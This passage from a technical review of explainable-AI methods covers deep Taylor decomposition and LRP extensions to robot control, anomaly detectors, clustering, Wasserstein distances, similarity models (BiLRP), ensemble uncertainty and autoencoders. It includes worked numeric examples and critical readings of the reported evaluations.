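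*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also studies a simulated arm with 26 muscles, the closest comparison with Kim and Choi's robots. The arm's inputs can be negative, and the paper uses the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 instead of flipping signs, again with the w²-rule in the first layer. In a task that required pressing the correct one of four buttons, the agents relied more on joint and muscle inputs than on vision. When the buttons moved during training, the relevance on the buttons in the image rose. Gradient maps showed the same tendency, but the difference was not statistically conclusive. The result suggests that fixed targets let an agent rely on joint and muscle inputs, which may also explain the large configuration shares in Kim and Choi's tasks.

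These attributions explain a network's output at one moment, but a small change in torque can alter what the robot sees and does afterwards. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measured this longer-term effect for OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot from two cameras, its joint state and a written instruction. The study divided each of 30 simulated tasks into phases, replaced one kind of input with an average or empty value during selected phases, and let the robot continue from the resulting state. It then used Shapley values to divide the task's success among the inputs in each phase.

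This ranking identified critical inputs better than one based on the immediate change in the robot's action. It scored 0.81 on a measure of how much success drops after replacing the top-ranked inputs, compared with 0.67 for the immediate-change ranking and 0.28 for a random one. Kim and Park didn't test DTD, but a torque attribution also concerns the immediate action, so it may miss the same delayed effects.

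In one group of tasks, the wrist camera mattered most at the start and the joint state later, much as Kim and Choi had found. In another, the wrist camera mattered early, but the fixed camera became more important towards the end. The shift from camera to joints therefore doesn't happen in all robot control tasks.

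## Anomaly, cluster and similarity scores

DTD needs layers to pass relevance through, but many common models have none. An anomaly detector, for example, may calculate its score directly from an input's distances to known data. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, rewrite such a score, without any training, as a small network that computes exactly the same value. They then apply a Taylor expansion to each layer.

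### An anomaly score as a soft minimum

Their detector is the one-class SVM, which learns from normal examples what typical data look like. Training selects some of the examples, the support vectors u_j, and gives each one a positive weight α_j. The weights add up to 1. The model scores a new input x by its weighted similarity to the support vectors:

g(x) = Σ_j α_j·exp(−d_j), with d_j = ‖x − u_j‖² / (2σ²)

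Here ‖x − u_j‖ is the distance between x and u_j, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. This version uses a Gaussian kernel, the most familiar of several similarity functions the method covers.

A low g(x) signals an anomaly, but g(x) itself is a poor quantity to explain. It is close to zero for any input far from the data, so it barely distinguishes a strange input from an extremely strange one. Kauffmann and colleagues require a measure of anomaly that is never negative and keeps growing with distance. For the Gaussian kernel they use o(x) = −log g(x), which two layers can compute:

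h_j = d_j − log α_j

o = −log Σ_j exp(−h_j)

The first layer computes h_j, the distance from the input to each support vector, adjusted for that vector's weight. The second layer takes a soft minimum of these values, which is close to the smallest h_j when that value is well below the others. An input therefore counts as anomalous only if it is far from every support vector.

An input only has to resemble some of the support vectors to count as normal. Kauffmann and colleagues explain normality with a different network, which adds up similarities, and they stop the attribution at the support vectors rather than continuing to the input variables. If x coincides with a lone support vector, similarity falls equally in every direction, so there is no reason to credit one input variable over another.

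### The root points and the rules

For the top layer, DTD needs values of h_j at which the soft minimum is zero. Kauffmann and colleagues subtract the score o from every h_j. This lowers the soft minimum by exactly o, and the slopes stay the same along the way, so the expansion has no remainder. Support vector j receives

R_j = p_j·o, with p_j = exp(−h_j) / Σ_j′ exp(−h_j′)

The fractions p_j add up to 1, so this step is conservative. Most of the relevance goes to the nearest support vectors.

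The next step expresses R_j as a function of the inputs. Kauffmann and colleagues treat p_j and the difference o − h_j as constants, which is correct as long as all the h_j change by the same amount. R_j is then a multiple of the squared distance plus a constant. A first-order expansion at the support vector would be useless because a squared distance has zero slope there. They use integrated gradients instead, along the line from x towards u_j, which gives

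R_i = Σ_j [(x_i − u_ij)² / ‖x − u_j‖²]·p_j·min(o, d_j)

Each support vector divides its relevance in proportion to the squared differences, so no input receives negative relevance.

Suppose two support vectors, at (0, 0) and (0, 2), have equal weights, and σ = 1. The input (2, 0) then has a score of 2.57.

| | Support vector (0, 0) | Support vector (0, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d_j | 2 | 4 |
| h_j | 2.69 | 4.69 |
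| p_j | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| R_j | 2.26 | 0.31 |
| Passed to x₁ | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| Passed to x₂ | 0 | 0.15 |

The first input gets 1.91 and the second 0.15, which leaves 0.50 of the score unassigned. This gap comes from the root in the top layer. Subtracting 2.57 from both squared distances would make the smaller one negative, which is impossible. The same happens for any input unless all the support vectors are equally far away, because the score is never below the smallest d_j. But the gap doesn't grow as the input becomes more anomalous. For the input (6, 0), the score is 18.57 and the unassigned part is still 0.50.

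The constants are a weaker point. For the support vector at (0, 2), the formula assumes a root at about (1.20, 0.80). There, p_j has risen from 0.12 to 0.40, and the support vector's relevance is 0.49 instead of zero. DTD has the same problem with the factor c_j in deep networks.

For another family of kernels, based on the Student t-distribution, the soft minimum is a harmonic mean. It scales in proportion to its inputs, so the root point for the top layer is at zero.

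### Tests of the anomaly heatmaps

Sensitivity analysis can miss an anomaly. If a single input variable has the value 2 and the support vectors are at 0 and 4, with equal weights and σ = 1, the anomaly score is 2. The slope of the score is zero at that point because moving away from one support vector means moving towards the other. Sensitivity analysis therefore assigns the variable zero relevance, while the DTD rule assigns it the full 2.

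Kauffmann and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 images. They trained the detector on 30,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels and added up the patch scores in each image. To test the methods, they removed one input at a time from the distance calculation, setting its difference from every support vector to zero, and measured how quickly the score fell. The usual test of overwriting relevant pixels doesn't work here because overwriting a pixel can make an image more anomalous.

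DTD lowered the score fastest for every kernel. The baselines were sensitivity analysis, the squared difference from the nearest support vector, the squared difference from the average pixel value, an edge detector and a random order. The last three were not competitive. With exponential kernels such as the Gaussian, the nearest-support-vector baseline approached DTD's performance. Kauffmann and colleagues report these results as curves, without summary scores.

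The test favors the DTD rule. With a single support vector, removing inputs in order of their squared differences lowers the score as fast as possible, and DTD ranks them in exactly that order. The comparison also left out Shapley values and integrated gradients applied to the whole score, which would have been stronger baselines.

In another test, normal images had a particular handwritten digit on the left and a blank panel on the right. When only the right side was abnormal, the heatmaps marked that side, and when both sides were abnormal, they marked both. A simpler detector measures each pixel's deviation relative to its usual variance, and its heatmap largely missed the left side when both were abnormal. The test mainly compares two detectors rather than two explanations of one model, because the simpler detector's heatmap comes directly from its own formula.

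The method also works on text. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a detector on neutral online comments, using only which words each comment contained, and applied it to personal attacks. In one sarcastic attack, "fantastic" received the most relevance, ahead of "idiot". They point out that the model cannot recognize irony, and that the word scored highly only because it is rare in neutral comments. Common words such as "the" also received relevance when they were missing from a comment.

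### Cluster membership

Clustering also uses distances, but to find which group of data an input is closest to. The k-means algorithm represents each cluster by a central point, or centroid, and assigns an input to the cluster with the nearest centroid. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) turn this assignment into a score by giving each cluster a probability that falls with the squared distance from its centroid. They explain the log-odds of cluster c, log(P_c / (1 − P_c)), which is zero when the input is as likely to be in the cluster as outside it.

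This score is a soft minimum over the competing clusters k. For each competitor, the first layer computes how much further away its centroid μ_k is than the cluster's own centroid μ_c:

h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k)·x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The squares of x cancel, leaving an ordinary linear layer. The soft minimum passes most of the relevance to the closest competitors, and the z-, z⁺- or z^B-rule then passes it down to the inputs.

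Suppose the input is (1, 1), its own centroid is (0, 0), and the competitors are at (4, 0) and (0, 10). The values of h_k are 8 and 80, so nearly all the relevance goes to the first competitor, for which h_k = 16 − 8x₁. The root is at x₁ = 2, halfway between the two centroids. A rule that leaves out the bias assigns the whole 8 to x₁. The z-rule with the bias as an extra input assigns −8 to x₁ and 16 to the bias, which wrongly makes x₁ look like evidence against membership.

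Even when several networks compute the same score, DTD requires one whose layers suit its rules. For kernel k-means, a variant of k-means that allows curved cluster boundaries, Kauffmann and colleagues rejected the obvious network because its first layer computed distances. They rearranged it to start with a linear layer, but the number of neurons in that layer grows with the square of the number of examples per cluster. Because DTD's results depend on how a network is built, whoever rewrites a model as a network can affect the explanation through their choice of layers.

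They tested the method on handwritten digits, with one cluster per digit. They replaced each image's pixels, in order of relevance, with those of a reference image, which was the nearest image where the evidence for the cluster reached zero. The DTD-based method lowered the evidence faster than sensitivity analysis and gradient × input did. Integrated gradients starting from the reference image and a simple decomposition of the squared difference from it did better still, but both had an advantage because they used the same reference image as the test. Both also require a search for that image that takes a lot of computation.

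Cluster explanations can also show that a clustering is better than its purity score suggests. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 newsgroups and found that purity, a measure of how well the clusters match the original newsgroups, was only 45%. In two messages that were from different newsgroups but in the same cluster, the heatmaps highlighted "evidence", along with related words such as "court" and "warrant". The cluster was reasonable even though it didn't follow the newsgroup labels. However, a few chosen messages can't show how many of the other mismatches were equally sensible.

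### Distances between datasets

In *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025) extend the approach from single inputs to whole datasets. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one dataset must move to turn it into another, using the matching that requires the least movement. Finding this matching is a complicated optimization, so they solve it once and hold the result constant, much as conservative propagation holds attention weights constant. The remaining computation has two layers, one that computes the distances between matched points and one that combines them.

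Suppose two equally weighted matches have points that differ by (3, 4) and (0, 1). The distances are 5 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance with exponent 2 is √((25 + 1)/2) = 3.61. The first match receives 25/26 of this, or 3.47, and the second receives 0.14. Each match divides its relevance among the features in proportion to their squared differences, as in the anomaly rule, so the first feature gets 1.25 in total and the second gets 2.36.

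These rules are modelled on LRP rather than derived from a Taylor expansion. For the exponents in this example, they are the same as gradient × input with the matching held constant. When the largest difference dominates the distance measure, Naumann and colleagues limit the exponent that divides relevance among features, because the heatmap would otherwise concentrate on too few features. They report that the method consistently outperformed their baselines across several datasets and kinds of Wasserstein distance.

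### Why similarity needs pairs

The simplest similarity score between two inputs x and x′ is the dot product, y = Σ_i x_i·x′_i. The score is zero when both inputs are zero, so the origin is a root. But the derivatives with respect to x_i and x′_i are x′_i and x_i, which are also zero at the origin. Every first-order term therefore vanishes, and an ordinary Taylor decomposition at the origin attributes none of the score to the inputs.

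The score comes from the second-order terms, which DTD normally treats as a remainder. The second derivative of the score with respect to x_i and x′_i is 1, so the term for that pair is x_i·x′_i. For the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), the pairs contribute 3 and 2, for a score of 5.

One could instead hold x′ fixed and expand in x alone. This conserves the score but gives all the relevance to one input, as happened with the two factors of a product in a transformer. Assigning relevance to pairs avoids dividing the product. It also suits the question better, since two pictures of birds are similar because both show an eye, not because of either eye alone.

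### Passing relevance to pairs of inputs

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed BiLRP for similarity scores that are dot products of features from a neural network. The network processes both inputs separately, and BiLRP passes relevance down from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons. The relevance model for a pair (j, j′) is x_j·x′_j′ times a constant. The root lies where both activations reach zero. A second-order expansion there gives

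R_ii′ = Σ_jj′ [x_i·ρ(w_ij)·x′_i′·ρ(w_i′j′) / Σ_ll′ x_l·ρ(w_lj)·x′_l′·ρ(w_l′j′)]·R_jj′, with ρ(w) = w + γ·w⁺

This is the γ-rule applied to both inputs at once. A pair of neurons receives relevance if both are active, neurons in the layer above respond to them, and those higher neurons are relevant as a pair.

Storing relevance for every pair would be impossible in a large network, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. But the rule factorizes. One can run ordinary LRP for each output feature m, once for each input, and then multiply and add the results:

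R_ii′ = Σ_m R_im·R′_i′m

With h features, this takes 2h runs of LRP. For an image network with many features, Eberle and colleagues first used a random projection to reduce the number to 100. In rectified networks without biases, the relevances of all pairs add up to the similarity score.

With γ = 0, BiLRP becomes Hessian × Product, the second-order counterpart of gradient × input. Suppose the only feature is max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the inputs are (2, 1) and (3, 1). The activations are 1 and 2, so the similarity is 2.

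| Pair | Hessian × Product | BiLRP, γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ and x′₁ | 6 | 3.2 |
| x₁ and x′₂ | −2 | −0.53 |
| x₂ and x′₁ | −3 | −0.8 |
| x₂ and x′₂ | 1 | 0.13 |

Both columns add up to 2, but Hessian × Product adds larger amounts that partly cancel. The last pair has positive relevance because two negative contributions multiply to a positive one. Removing x₂ and x′₂ would still raise the similarity to 6, because it would also remove the two negative pairs. A pair's relevance is therefore not the effect of removing its features.

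### Tests of BiLRP

To test explanation methods against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. The correct explanation gives relevance only to the matching digits. They scored each method by the cosine similarity between its heatmap and the correct one.

Two simple baselines scored poorly. One squared the product of the two input values, which ignores the network, and the other squared the second derivative, which ignores the input values. Hessian × Product did much better but added spurious negative relevance. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed much of this and scored highest. Eberle and colleagues found this best γ on the same task, so the lead over Hessian × Product may be somewhat overstated.

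They argue that the trained network should have the same explanation as the counting rule because both compute the same function. But LRP isn't implementation invariant, so two implementations of the same function can get different explanations.

The more convincing evidence comes from testing predictions based on the heatmaps. Eberle and colleagues compared similarity scores from different layers of VGG-16 on faces and old astronomical illustrations. At layer 31, the last before the classifier, relevance was concentrated on a few details such as the eyes or nose, while at layer 17 it covered more of the image. They suspected that layer 31 had discarded features needed to tell faces apart, and tested this by training simple classifiers on each layer's activations.

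| Dataset | Accuracy, layer 17 | Accuracy, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained Facial Images | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Astronomical illustrations | 0.98 | 0.96 |

On all three datasets, layer 17 also did better than the other three layers tested. This result supports the heatmaps, but one might have guessed it without them, because higher layers of a classifier often transfer less well to new tasks.

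BiLRP also showed that a measure of how well VGG-16's features tolerate movement was misleading, because part of the apparent tolerance came from objects that hadn't moved. Eberle and colleagues scored how similar the features were for neighbouring video frames compared with frames in general. The score rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31. But in a clip of a footballer taking a corner, much of the similarity came from the stationary corner flag, and in a golf clip it came from a small red object in the grass.

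### Disagreement between models

Explanations of uncertainty can also involve pairs of inputs. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and the variance of their predictions is a common measure of uncertainty. If each model's relevances add up to its prediction, the variance is the sum of the covariances between the relevances of all pairs of inputs. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) uses this to extend LRP, gradient × input and other methods to explain uncertainty.

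For example, suppose two models give the inputs relevances of (3, 1) and (1, 1). The predictions are 4 and 2, with a variance of 1 that comes entirely from the first input. If the relevances are instead (3, 1) and (1, 3), both models predict 4 and the variance is zero. Each input now has a variance of 1, but the negative covariances cancel these variances, so the models' disagreement appears in the explanation but not in the uncertainty score. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of models. The paper applies the method to data that differ from the training set and to volatile electricity prices.

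### Reconstruction errors

An autoencoder compresses an input and then reconstructs it. If it was trained only on normal data, it reconstructs anomalies badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. Explaining this score by each input value's own error, or residual, can misidentify the anomaly, because one abnormal value can distort the reconstruction of others.

Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, therefore pass the error back through the network. They hold the input x fixed and treat the error as a function of the reconstruction x̂. The only root is a perfect reconstruction, x̂ = x. The squared error has zero slope there, so they need a second-order expansion, as with similarity. The squares involve no products of different outputs, so each output neuron receives its own term:

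R_i = (x_i − x̂_i)² / m

where m is the number of inputs. For absolute errors, a first-order expansion gives |x_i − x̂_i| / m. The z⁺-rule takes the relevance down through most of the network, with the w²- or z^B-rule in the first layer.

The first step is exact, but its result doesn't fit the z⁺-rule well. The rule relies on a neuron's relevance falling to zero as its activation does. If the autoencoder reconstructs a value of 1 as 0.4, the squared error is 0.36. Lowering the reconstructed value to zero raises the error to 1, and the error reaches zero only if the reconstructed value rises to 1. The relevances still add up to the error, but the derivation makes sense only for values that the autoencoder has reconstructed too high.

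Kobayashi and colleagues first tested the method on database logs with 21 features. They altered one feature of a normal record and checked whether each method ranked it among the most relevant. Residuals worked well when the feature was set to zero or a random value. In a harder version, they chose the value so that the altered feature was still reconstructed well while the others were not. Residuals then did poorly, but propagating the error still identified the altered feature. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by changing the inputs many times, gave comparable results but took 1,000 to 10,000 times as long.

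The second test used photographs of damaged objects. The table gives the average precision for absolute errors, which is higher when the relevances better separate damaged pixels from undamaged ones.

| Object and damage | Residuals | Propagated error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor, bent lead | 0.104 | 0.027 |
| Transistor, cut lead | 0.082 | 0.038 |
| Transistor, damaged case | 0.061 | 0.122 |
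| Transistor, misplaced | 0.494 | 0.888 |
| Bottle, large break | 0.305 | 0.366 |
| Bottle, small break | 0.206 | 0.340 |
| Bottle, contamination | 0.148 | 0.369 |
| Hazelnut, crack | 0.478 | 0.317 |
| Hazelnut, hole | 0.455 | 0.240 |
| Hazelnut, print | 0.661 | 0.557 |
| Overall | 0.298 | 0.328 |

Each method did better on five kinds of damage, and the propagated error leads overall only because of the misplaced transistor. Without that row, residuals would average about 0.28 and the propagated error about 0.26. With squared errors, the propagated error's overall lead was only 0.304 to 0.298.

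Kobayashi and colleagues respond that average precision may be the wrong measure. On the hazelnuts, their heatmaps spread into the area next to the damage, while the residuals marked unrelated edges of the nut but fewer pixels in total. But spreading beyond the damage is also a fault when the goal is to locate it, and residuals need no extra computation. Propagating the error is easier to justify for the database logs, where an abnormal value can itself have a small residual.
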